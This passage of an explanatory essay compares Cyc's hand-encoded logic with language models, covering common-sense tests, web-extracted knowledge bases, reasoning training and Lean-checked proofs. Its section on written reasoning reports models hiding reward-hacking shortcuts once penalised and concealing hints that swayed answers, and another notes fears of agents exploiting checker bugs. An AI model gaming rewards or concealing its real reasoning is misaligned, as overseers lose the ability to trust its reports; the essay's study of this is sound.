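The exam is also weaker evidence about common sense than its name suggests. Only 16 of the 544 prompts come under common-sense and physical reasoning, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. These include, by Rojas's count, the 31% of wrong answers that misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture and the 23% that miscounted objects. A model that counts five steamless mugs where there are four has misread the picture, but it may still know that hot coffee steams.

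Vision itself is a serious weakness. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 problems that require a careful look around a picture, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved nine problems. Other visual mistakes are closer to failures of what Lenat meant by common sense. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks. Misperception caused 53% of them, 41% were failures to infer something the picture implied, such as a quantity hidden from view, and only 5% were errors of abstract reasoning.

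Writing more assertions by hand would not have fixed the first kind of failure. Lenat and Marcus suspected that even ordinary English might not be able to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener, and a formal language would hardly do better.

### Walking to the car wash

In 2023 Lenat and Marcus asked ChatGPT their own questions that no person would get wrong. It answered that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. It also gave wrong answers about whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, and whether skateboard wheels that aren't round would work as well as round ones.

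These are anecdotes about one chatbot. They have also been in print since 2023, so a newer model that answers the questions correctly might have been trained on text about them. In the Romeo question, unlike the other two, ChatGPT had just stated the fact it needed, so the mistake didn't come from a gap in its knowledge of the plot. Most of the failures that researchers documented in 2026 look like this one.

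In the best known of them, a person wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, since the car has to be there. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times, and the model recommended walking every time. Adding details about the car and where it was parked raised the share of correct answers only to 30%. Telling the model to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised it to 85%, apparently because the model then had to state that the goal was a clean car.

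The instruction was much less effective inside longer prompts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up, tested it on the newer Sonnet 4.6. By itself, the instruction produced 100 correct answers out of 100. Inside two longer sets of instructions, like those companies give a model in a finished product, it produced correct answers 0% and 30% of the time. In the better case, only two answers out of 20 both recommended driving and noted that the car had to be at the car wash.

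A model's failure on one silly question might be a fluke, so *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,145 requests that contain a hidden impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, or preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today. Each request includes prices, distances or schedules that suggest a calculation is needed. To pass, a model has to point out the impossibility and refuse to produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, passed 54.8% of the time, and eight of the 12 passed less than 30% of the time. The models did worse on requests that contained more numbers.

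Those scores are low partly by design. Wu and colleagues screened their requests with a strong model, and when it detected a problem too easily, they had the request rewritten to hide the problem better. They say the scores do not estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

Their follow-up is more informative about common sense. In many cases a model noted the impossibility but supplied a plan anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did this in 44% of all requests. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact again, without the prices and schedules. Each of the four then gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time, so in these cases the models had the knowledge but failed to act on it. The result doesn't cover cases where a model showed no sign of noticing anything wrong, as in 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers. Some of those might be real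 gaps in knowledge.

Models can also ignore a condition stated in the question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes 500 questions about everyday choices between two options. Each question included the condition that decided the answer, but also something that suggested the wrong option. The error rate ranged from 3.6% for Google's Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek's chat model, where guessing would give 50%. A store of unstated facts would not help with these questions, because they already contain the deciding fact.

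### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model that correctly answers "drive" may not have inferred the reason. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, wrote two versions of each of 100 scenarios to test for this. One version had a hidden condition like the one in the car wash question, and the other removed that condition but kept the misleading detail. For example, the person might be going to the car wash only to buy a gift voucher, so walking would be fine.

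Seven of the 14 models scored 13 to 29 percentage points lower once the condition was gone. Llama 4 fell from 79% to 51%. These models tended to choose the cautious option, which accounted for some of their correct answers. Two of OpenAI's open models made the opposite error, missing the condition when it applied. The other five were roughly balanced.

This casts doubt on a hopeful result from Wu and colleagues, who found that a short instruction to check whether a task is feasible raised two models' scores considerably. Every request in their test is impossible, so an instruction that made a model more likely to call any request impossible would also raise its score. Li and colleagues tried several such instructions on both versions of their scenarios. The models got barely any better at identifying real conditions and became much more prone to reporting conditions that weren't there. Letting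 four models think at length before answering had a similar effect, and none of them then got more than 22% of the harmless versions right.

Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell, from a model's internal activity, which version of a scenario the model was processing. They tested two models whose weights are public, and the classifier was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. They concluded that the models register the hidden condition even when they answer wrongly. That conclusion may be too strong, because the two versions differ in wording and the classifier could be detecting that difference.

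A second experiment avoids some of that difficulty. Li and colleagues ran a version of the question that stated the condition, copied part of the network's internal activity, and inserted it while the network processed the original question. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 600 and had little effect on scenarios without the condition. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect. The diagnosis that models know the condition but fail to use it therefore has good support in Qwen3-14B but remains a guess for GPT-OSS-20B.

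### Breadth and reliability

Lenat was right that writers leave common sense out, and if anything he understated the problem, because text also makes rare things seem more common than they are. But language models still learned from text that lighters don't work under water, without anyone entering it as a rule. They also learned enough other everyday knowledge to match ordinary people on tests that researchers designed to expose a lack of common sense.

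Lenat and Marcus blamed ChatGPT's blunders on both weak knowledge and weak reasoning. Evidence from 2026 suggests that weak knowledge explains few of the mistakes strong models make in text. Lenat and Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up much better. A model can answer correctly, when asked, that a car wash needs a car and still advise the car's owner to walk there. Cyc could also fail to use a fact it contained when a query timed out.

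No one knows how often this happens in normal use. The First Exam and the impossible requests both use questions that were selected because models tended to miss them, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses but a poor way to estimate how common they are. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since April 2026, when Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which did best on the impossible requests, came out.

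## Was hand-encoding the only mistake?

Since the early 2000s, people have tried to find easier ways than Cyc's to collect explicit statements of common sense, first with volunteers, then with programs that extract them from web pages, and most recently with language models. They have collected far more statements than Cyc ever held. If hand-encoding was Cyc's only mistake, those collections should have produced at least some of the general ability Lenat expected from Cyc.

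### Cheaper entry at Cycorp

Cycorp made some of the first attempts itself. In 2001, when Cyc had about 1.5 million assertions, the company released OpenCyc and hoped the public would help. Lenat predicted that people on the internet would enter ten million assertions in 2002 alone and more each year after, but nothing like this happened.

In 2005 Cycorp launched a game called FACTory. Players marked statements as true, false or senseless, or said they didn't know, and scored points for agreeing with the majority. Lenat said that some people played for 50 hours a month, but the game never got past its test version, and Liu could find no figure for how much knowledge it produced. Cycorp posted another 15,764 statements on Twitter between 2008 and 2011, asking readers whether each was true. A player can judge a statement much faster than an expert can write one in CycL, but someone or something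 has to write the statement first, so a game like this speeds up checking knowledge more than entering it.

Cyc could supply some of the candidate facts. In 2005 Cynthia Matuszek, Michael Witbrock and colleagues described a tool that searched the web to fill gaps in Cyc's knowledge. To find out where someone was born, for example, it searched for a half-finished sentence about their birthplace. The tool translated what it found into CycL and threw out anything that contradicted the knowledge base. People then reviewed the rest.

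In *Obituary for Cyc*, Liu estimates that an assertion cost about $5 between 1990 and 2010 and about $0.70 after 2015. Liu considers several possible causes. Cyc's existing knowledge may have made new entries easier, which would modestly support Lenat's pump. But most of the later assertions were probably for business customers, and a company's written rules are easier to formalise than people's intuitions about fruit and vegetables. Costs also fall with practice in most industries, and a sevenfold saving over three decades is not unusual.

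The estimates are rough. Liu's own totals for the whole project work out to almost $7 an assertion, more than either rate, and Lenat's 1995 figures give $10 if a person-year costs $100,000.

If the later price of $0.70 per assertion is even roughly right, though, money was no longer the main obstacle. Lenat had estimated a typical person's knowledge at 100 million assertions, and Cyc was about 70 million short. The rest would have cost $49 million, about a quarter of what the project had already spent. General knowledge might have cost more than business rules, but a large technology company that believed in the threshold could have paid several times $49 million.

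### NELL: a program that read the web

Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University tried to do without most of the people who encode knowledge by hand. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) describes the group's system, NELL (the Never-Ending Language Learner), which ran day and night from January 2010. The group gave it a few hundred categories and relations, about a dozen examples of each, and 500 million web pages, later increased to 1.2 billion.

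Suppose NELL starts with a few names of cities. It looks for phrases that often appear next to them, such as "mayor of", and treats other names that follow "mayor of" as possible cities. Those names lead to more phrases, which lead to more names. But one bad phrase can bring in bad names, which can bring in more bad phrases.

The group's defence was to check the results of more than 4,100 learning tasks against each other, using over a million constraints. Separate methods classified each name by its spelling (many cities end in "burgh"), the words around it, the layout of the page and sometimes pictures, and their results were supposed to agree. A beverage could not also be a city. If NELL linked two names as a zoo and the city it was in, the first also had to be classified as a zoo and the second as a city. After each round NELL updated its knowledge base, then retrained all its methods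 on the result.

By July 2017 NELL had collected about 117 million candidate facts, but it had high confidence in only 3.81 million of them, about 3%. Its accuracy improved over the years but varied widely by subject. Among its thousand highest-ranked candidates, well over 95% were right for rivers and parts of the body, but far fewer than half were right for capital cities.

Some of NELL's mistakes led to more mistakes. NELL correctly learned that "quarterback" and "first base" are positions in sport, but it also began to treat phrases ending in "layer" as positions, including "cloud layer". It had no easy way to detect this error. People sent in 85,088 corrections over the first 802 rounds. New facts also became harder to find once NELL had the common ones. The first emotions it listed included "gladness" and "loneliness", while later entries included "cavilingness" and phrases that weren't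 emotions.

Mitchell and colleagues recognised the underlying problem, that a program like NELL can check whether its conclusions are consistent but not whether they are true. In pretraining, a language model's predictions are corrected against the real next word, but NELL used its own knowledge base as training data, so it trained on its own mistakes. Hand-encoding did not cause this flaw, and entering facts faster would have made it worse.

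NELL did learn some everyday facts, such as that people serve biscuits with tea and wear gloves with a warm coat. It also found hundreds of thousands of if-then rules by looking for patterns in its own facts. But it had no methods for reasoning about time or space, and it kept searching for new countries long after it had found nearly all of them.

### Google's Knowledge Vault

Google had a better starting point in Freebase, a large knowledge base it owned that people had helped to build. *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) used Freebase to judge what Google's programs extracted from the web. It stored each fact as a subject–relation–object triple with a probability attached.

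Four programs extracted candidate facts from the web, using ordinary prose, tables, page structure, and labels that site owners had added. Another part of the system used only Freebase to estimate how likely a fact was to be true. It had found, for example, that people attended the same school as their siblings 55% of the time. A final program combined both kinds of evidence.

The combination could raise the estimated probability of a fact that the text supported only weakly. Two web pages contained weak evidence that the hockey player Barry Richter had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and the extraction programs gave this a probability of 0.14. Freebase already recorded that he was born and raised in Madison, which increased the estimate to 0.61. Lenat had always said that background knowledge helps a reader in this way.

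The Vault contained 1.6 billion candidate facts. Adding evidence from Freebase raised the number with a probability of at least 90% from about 100 million to 271 million, and around a third of these were new to Freebase. Very few of the high-confidence facts came from reading in Lenat's sense. Before the Freebase evidence was added, the program that read prose had found 7.1 million of them, and the one that used page structure had found 94 million.

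In the researchers' main test, the probabilities were well calibrated, with about 90% of the facts rated at 90% being true. But that test used Freebase to decide which facts were true. When people judged a sample instead, the system's score for telling true facts from false ones fell from 0.96 to 0.87, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

According to *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (2023), Google kept the Vault out of production partly because it fell short of 99% accuracy. If 271 million facts were each 90% certain, about 27 million of them would be wrong. Google succeeded with another product, its Knowledge Graph, which relied on human curation and existing databases and had about 18 billion facts when Dong and colleagues wrote. Chaudhri and colleagues point out that commercial knowledge graphs of this kind mostly describe particular people, places and organisations,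 and avoid common sense altogether.

Dong and colleagues thought common sense might be hard to get from text even with a perfect reading program, and suggested crowdsourcing it. Thirty years into Cyc, a well-funded team that disagreed with Lenat about hand-encoding still shared his reason for it. They also doubted that triples could express something like the difference between running and jogging.

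### Statements written by language models

Language models removed that obstacle, because they had already learned a great deal of common sense and could produce it when prompted. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021), Peter West, Yejin Choi and colleagues gave GPT-3 everyday events and had it generate likely causes, effects and reactions. They compared the results with ATOMIC, a collection of similar statements written by paid workers.

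GPT-3 produced about 6.5 million statements, roughly ten times as many as the workers had. Human raters accepted about 87% of the workers' statements and 79% of GPT-3's. The researchers then trained a second, smaller model on human judgments to filter out bad statements. With the filter at its strictest setting, raters accepted about 96% of what remained. For this kind of knowledge, the filtered collection was both larger and better than the hand-encoded one.

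The GPTKB project has done the same for encyclopedic facts on a larger scale. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) started with one name, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and asked GPT-4o-mini for facts about him as triples. They then repeated the request for every named thing in the answers, which led to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. They stopped after ten levels and 27 hours, with 101 million triples.

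*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with GPT-4.1. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a third version, from August 2026. The table gives the results of automatically checking about 1,000 triples from each version against web searches. The cost per true triple is the total cost divided by the estimated number of true triples.

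| Version | Language model | Triples | Cost | True | False | Cost per true triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | $3,500 | 31% | 7% | $0.00011 |
| GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | $14,136 | 75.5% | 19.5% | $0.00019 |
| GPTKB 2.0 (2026) | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | 38.4 million | $6,992 | 92.8% | 0.5% | $0.00020 |

The 2026 method produces about 25,000 true triples for the price of one Cyc assertion in Liu's first period. This comparison favors the newer method, because a triple usually contains less information than a CycL assertion, and the costs exclude the researchers' wages and the enormous expense of training the models. But even after a large correction, the newer method would still be far cheaper.

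The rise in accuracy looks real but is probably smaller than it first appears. In 2024 the check classed 61% of triples as plausible, which meant the search results fitted the statement without confirming it, so many of those were probably true. In 2026 the program doing the checking also received a short description of each subject. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper on the website, reports that without the description the share judged true fell to 80% and the share judged false rose to 7.7%. Those figures are a fairer comparison with the 2025 version, which had no descriptions. When people checked 200 triples from the new version, they judged 94.5% true and 2% false.

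Much of the work in 2026 was deciding which thing a name refers to. "Munich", for example, may be a city or a 2005 film. For each new name, the program showed the model the triple in which the name had appeared and descriptions of up to five similar entries, then asked whether the name referred to any of them. Matching by name alone gave the Eurozone 365 members. The new method gave it 30, closer to the correct 21. Cyc's staff never had this difficulty, because they chose a separate term for each meaning as they went.

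The first version also lacked many statements that followed logically from ones it had. It contained 318,000 statements that one person was married to another, but only 8,000 of them also appeared in reverse. A single rule in Cyc could add the missing statements, but it would also copy the mistakes in the existing ones, which included at least one made-up spouse.

A language model also doesn't contain a fixed list of facts that someone could copy out. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, ran the GPTKB method ten times on ancient Babylon with the same model and settings. Each run produced about 1,700 named things, but any two runs shared only about a third of the names. Some of the names that didn't match were different wordings for the same thing. With three other models, the process hadn't finished after 96 hours. One of them was inventing Babylonian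 names by repeating a syllable, and the process treated each new name as another entry to investigate.

### What the collections could do

These projects were good at producing statements, but none of the resulting knowledge bases became a general problem-solver, and NELL did not start doing research. In 2014 the Knowledge Vault could return a probable birthplace for Barack Obama but couldn't yet answer questions that required combining several facts. The Vault and the first two versions of GPTKB reached Lenat's figure of 100 million for a typical person's knowledge, but most of their facts concern particular people and things, and his figure was meant to include common sense.

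GPTKB is especially hard to reconcile with the view that general ability comes from explicit statements. The language model could write essays, translate and solve problems before anyone extracted triples from it, while the extracted knowledge base can do none of this. The knowledge base is useful because researchers can count its entries, search them and look for bias, which is much harder to do with billions of weights. Hu and colleagues present it chiefly as a way to study what the model contains.

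West and colleagues also trained a neural network on their filtered collection of statements. It was better than GPT-3 at producing new statements of the same kind, even though GPT-3 was about a hundred times larger. Carefully selected common sense did improve a machine, as Lenat would have expected, but it did so as training text for a neural network, with no inference engine involved.

### The reply from richer logic

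A defender of Cyc can object that none of this tested Cyc's design. NELL, the Vault and GPTKB mostly stored triples, which Lenat considered far too weak for what people know. The objection has some force. A triple has room for only two things and a relation, but the distance between two cities involves three things, the cities and a number. In GPTKB 2.0, GPT-5.1 got around this by creating a relation called `distanceToDresden` to record that Chemnitz is 75 kilometres away. Every other city would need its own relation. Cyc's team had given up frames partly for the same reason.

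Chaudhri and colleagues also find triples too limited for general knowledge. Their example is a drug that may increase a gene's activity in one context and reduce it in another. Their proposed resource would therefore use a more expressive language than today's large public knowledge bases.

There was one good outside test of what richer logic could do. In the early 2000s Vulcan, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company, paid three teams to encode about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook in systems that would then take an exam on them. The teams, from Cycorp, the research institute SRI International and the small German company Ontoprise, worked for about six months. The questions were new to all three systems and resembled those in the Advanced Placement exam, which American students take for university credit. Chemistry professors marked both the answers and the explanations.

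Noah Friedland and colleagues reported in *Project Halo* (2004) that the systems performed at about the level of a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, close to the human median. This was impressive for programs that had to work out their answers from stored principles and explain those answers. The result shows that explicit statements in a rich logic can support real problem-solving on a subject that people have encoded well.

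Encoding was also expensive, at roughly $10,000 a page, or about $10 million for a thousand-page textbook. Cycorp was the only team that started with two decades of accumulated common-sense knowledge, but it did not outperform the others. Ontoprise did about as well without a comparable store of knowledge, and the graders found Cyc's explanations long-winded. Chemistry problems may not need much common sense, in which case the exam was a poor test of Cyc's common-sense knowledge. But it was a fair test of whether that knowledge helps with a new subject, and Lenat had expected it to help.

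The appeal to richer logic therefore helps Lenat's position less than it first seems to. Cyc had an expressive language and tens of millions of assertions, but it didn't become a general system. Programs that read the web and language models then supplied far more statements in simpler form, and that didn't produce a general system either. A defender has to argue that richness and quantity would work together, though each has failed separately. Nobody has tried combining them at scale, because nobody has shown that a machine can write millions of accurate statements in CycL or a similar language. GPT-3's one published attempt was garbled. Newer models are much better at formal languages, so the experiment may now be feasible.

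Even a success would not support Lenat's original claim that a system must hold its knowledge as logical statements to be intelligent at all, because language models acquired broad ability without them. Explicit statements might still make such a model more reliable, as Google's insistence on 99% accuracy suggests for a product that gives people facts, but that is a much smaller role than Lenat intended for them.

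## Do language models need a separate reasoner?

Lenat and Marcus wanted an inference engine alongside the language model to provide reasoning in steps, correct reasoning, and a record that a person can audit. They treated the three as going together, which was natural for anyone used to Cyc, but a language model can have one without the others. It can write out steps that are wrong, find a correct proof without a logic engine, or give a clear line of reasoning that isn't how it reached its answer.

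### Learning to write out the steps

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token it produces, however hard the question is. If it has to answer a long sum at once, all the work must fit into a single pass through the network. If it writes down intermediate results first, it can read them as it produces later tokens, so the text serves as working memory and a longer solution gets more calculation.

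In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a large model would work through a problem step by step if its prompt included a few worked examples. On a set of school-level word problems, Google's PaLM model got 18% right when the examples gave only answers and 57% when they also gave the working. A few months later Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got much of the same gain without examples, by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Neither group retrained the models, which had presumably learned to do this from the many worked solutions in their training text.

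Prompting made models write steps but did little to make the steps good. Developers then turned to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes whatever led to a reward more likely. OpenAI released its first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed method in January 2025. Suppose a model attempts one mathematics problem 16 times, and a program finds that four of the final answers match the known one. Each correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0, so the average is 0.25. The training program then scores every attempt against the others:

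score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The four correct attempts score about +1.73 and the twelve wrong ones about −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make every token in the correct attempts slightly more likely and every token in the wrong ones slightly less likely. Nobody tells the model which steps were good. Over many problems, habits such as checking a result or abandoning a dead end become more common because they lead to correct answers more often. After this kind of training, DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero went from 16% to 71% on a 2024 American competition for school students.

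Reasoning in steps therefore did not require an inference engine. Lenat's defenders can point out that the program that marks the answers is separate software with exact rules. But developers use it only in training, and it checks only the final answer, so it also rewards solutions in which two mistakes cancel out.

### A correct proof with no checker in sight

Unsolved research problems are a harder test than competition problems, which have known answers, and in 2026 AI models solved several famous ones. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented faster algorithms for two standard problems in computer science, based on a discovery by an internal Anthropic model. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every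 two of the *n* points in a network. The textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps, and nobody had reduced either exponent in decades of work. Computer scientists came to assume that nobody could, and used that assumption to explain why many other problems were hard.

The new algorithms take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. For a list of a million numbers, the smaller 3SUM exponent saves roughly 1% before counting overhead, so it won't save time in practice. But any reduction in the exponent refutes the assumption.

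Researchers had already shown that both problems reduce to computing only certain entries in a huge square table, the product of a tall, thin table of numbers and a short, wide one. Computing those entries individually is slow, while the fast methods compute every entry. The model took a fast method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, identified the operations that served only unwanted entries, and left most of them out. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with better-known formulas and failed.

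An Anthropic employee had asked the model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depended on a related problem being hard. The model instead developed a faster way to solve that problem, first for average cases and then for the worst cases. The session produced 16 million output tokens with no human input.

The published account mentions no proof checker in that session. Anthropic shared the algorithm in September with the two researchers, who worked through it, simplified it and extended it. They had already finished writing the paper when Anthropic used a model to certify the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. By mid-November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) had a different fast algorithm for 3SUM, which takes about five pages to explain in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*. People therefore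 had good reasons, independent of Lean, to believe the result.

This is strong evidence that a language model can reason correctly, at length and about something new without a separate reasoner. It is much weaker evidence that models usually do, since one success doesn't show how many wrong proofs they produce on other problems. One of the two researchers later tested public Claude models on a closely related set of conjectures. With Coppersmith's paper and some old notes on the right approach, two models each refuted the conjectures in under half an hour. Without the notes, both failed on all three tries. In one failed try, the model wrote that it didn't think a refutation existed along that route. That was wrong, and a reader who didn't already know the answer would have had no easy way to tell.

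### What a proof checker adds

A very short proof in Lean looks like this:

`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The part before `:=` states that two whole numbers have the same sum in either order. The part after it gives the reason, here an earlier theorem. A small program called the kernel checks that the reason proves exactly that statement. If someone cited a theorem about multiplication instead, the kernel would reject the line. Longer proofs combine steps like this, which lead back to a few axioms.

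Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Cyc's general theorem prover, which Lenat's team switched off, had to find its own proofs. When a language model works with Lean, the model can propose a proof and Lean's kernel checks it. In most of the hybrids that Lenat and Marcus sketched, Cyc would instead supply the reasoning and the language model would put it into English.

Checking matters most in long arguments. Suppose a model gets one line of proof in a million wrong, on average, and its mistakes are independent. In a proof of 17 million lines, it would make about 17 mistakes, and its chance of making none would be about one in 24 million. With a checker, each mistake produces an error message, and the model can try that line again.

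In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof paired a language model with the proof checker Lean, and learned by writing proofs and keeping those that passed. People translated that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry then solved four of the six, a silver-medal score, though some solutions took up to three days. A year later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google solved five of the six new problems in ordinary English, within the contest's time limit. The problems were different and the models newer, so the comparison isn't clean, but a checker was clearly not essential at that level. Lean did save labour, because people had to mark the English solutions but not the steps of AlphaProof's proofs.

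No panel of markers could have checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved it, and released 17 million lines of Lean code without a readable paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A referee reading ten pages a day would need 68 years. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge called his attempt at a readable version an "unreadable travesty of slop".

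The checking took about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof after confirming four things:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
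- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, as did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

The last check guards against bugs in the checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof it was supposed to. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked. He still built `con-leche`, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and it accepted the Riemann proof.

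Lean was certainly essential for convincing anyone else, but it is less clear how much it helped Alpöge and Claude find the argument. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he steered the work towards a combination of two ideas that had already succeeded in a simpler setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". He adds that they "also formalized the arguments", which suggests that the ideas came first, but he doesn't say whether Lean's error messages guided the search.

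Two results between these cases had both a written paper and a Lean proof. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company had put the whole solution into Lean. In October, Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted another standard assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each of *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions that involve up to three variables each. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with *n*.

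| 2026 result | Part played by Lean | How far people understand the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM and shortest paths | Certified the main results after the paper was finished | Experts have explained and simplified it |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI formalised the results | A 166-page paper sets it out |
| Exponential time hypothesis | Anthropic formalised the result | The paper's own label reads "some parts" |
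| Riemann hypothesis | The only form in which anyone could check the proof | Explaining the new ideas is still to come |

Models have also become good at translating arguments into formal language, which matters for any revival of Cyc. OpenAI took 17 hours to verify its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) roughly estimates that people would need 132,800 hours for the same job, based on 40 hours for each page of an undergraduate textbook and 20 times that for each page of research. Even if the total is ten times too high, people would have needed several working years. Encoding the chemistry textbook for Project Halo, by contrast, cost around $10,000 a page.

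This works most easily in mathematics, because a mistranslated step usually doesn't fit with the others and the kernel rejects it. But the kernel can't detect a mistranslated theorem, since the proof of the wrong statement may still be correct. Experts therefore still have to check whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. For the Riemann hypothesis they had to check one definition, whereas a system that translated a patient's history into logic would need every sentence checked as carefully.

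### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

Most questions people ask an AI have no formal statement to prove. Anyone who wants to audit the answer has to read the model's written reasoning and hope that it reflects how the model got there. Google found a reason to doubt that it does when it accidentally applied a training penalty to a model's written reasoning. The penalty was for shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

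Reinforcement learning makes this result unsurprising. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts, but then it loses the reward they bring. If it keeps taking them and just stops writing about them, it avoids the penalty and keeps the reward. A developer who looked only at the written reasoning would have thought the training was working better than it was. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes while reasoning.

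Some shortcuts went unmentioned even without the penalty, as the starting figure of 11.2% shows. Anthropic researchers had found a similar gap in 2025, when they slipped hints about the answer into questions and looked at cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the rest, the models gave other reasons for an answer that the hint had evidently changed.

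Cyc shows the user the same chain of assertions it used to reach its conclusion. If someone deletes a premise, the engine can no longer reach the conclusion by that route. A language model's written steps influence its answer, because they become part of its input, but so do calculations inside the network that never appear in the text. Lenat and Marcus wanted to use logic so that the steps shown would be the steps used, and this part of their argument has held up best. Better reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because a model can give the right answer while its written steps are wrong about how it got there.

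A formal proof avoids the difficulty differently. Its validity doesn't depend on what went on inside the model, so nobody has to trust the model's account of itself. But people can't always follow a proof that a machine can check. Lenat and Marcus wrote that even long logical arguments could be both trustworthy and interpretable, because the full line of reasoning is always available. The Riemann proof is a counterexample. All 17 million lines are available and the result is certain, yet mathematicians still have to work out why it is true. Lenat and Marcus also wanted explanations to be as concise as the situation calls for, and a complete record doesn't provide that by itself.

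### Adding logic to everyday questions

In 2023 Theo Olausson, Alex Gu and colleagues tested whether a logic engine makes a language model more accurate. They had a model translate a set of premises and a conclusion into logic, and a theorem prover checked whether the conclusion followed. They repeated the translation several times and took the majority result. On artificial puzzles that stated every relevant fact, GPT-4 with the prover scored 26 percentage points higher than GPT-4 writing out its own steps. On puzzles in more natural English, the two did about equally well.

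The researchers found that the translations sometimes omitted facts that the English left unstated. People fill in such facts without noticing, but a theorem prover can't continue without them. This supports Lenat's view that reasoning about ordinary life needs a large stock of unstated premises. It also exposes a weakness in the hybrid, because the language model may have learned the missing fact, but the prover can't use it unless the translation includes it. Models have improved a lot since 2023, so the 26-point gain is weak evidence of what a prover would add now.

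Tudor and colleagues describe a hybrid closer to the one Lenat wanted, in which a language model handles the English and their logic system, s(CASP), does the reasoning. In a restaurant assistant built this way, the model turns each message from a customer into logical facts. The logic program checks these against what the customer has already said, and discards anything inconsistent or asks about it. It keeps asking questions until it has the details it needs for a recommendation, such as the kind of food, the budget and whether children are coming. It then applies its rules, and the language model puts the result and the reasons into English. If the customer changes the subject, the assistant steers the conversation back.

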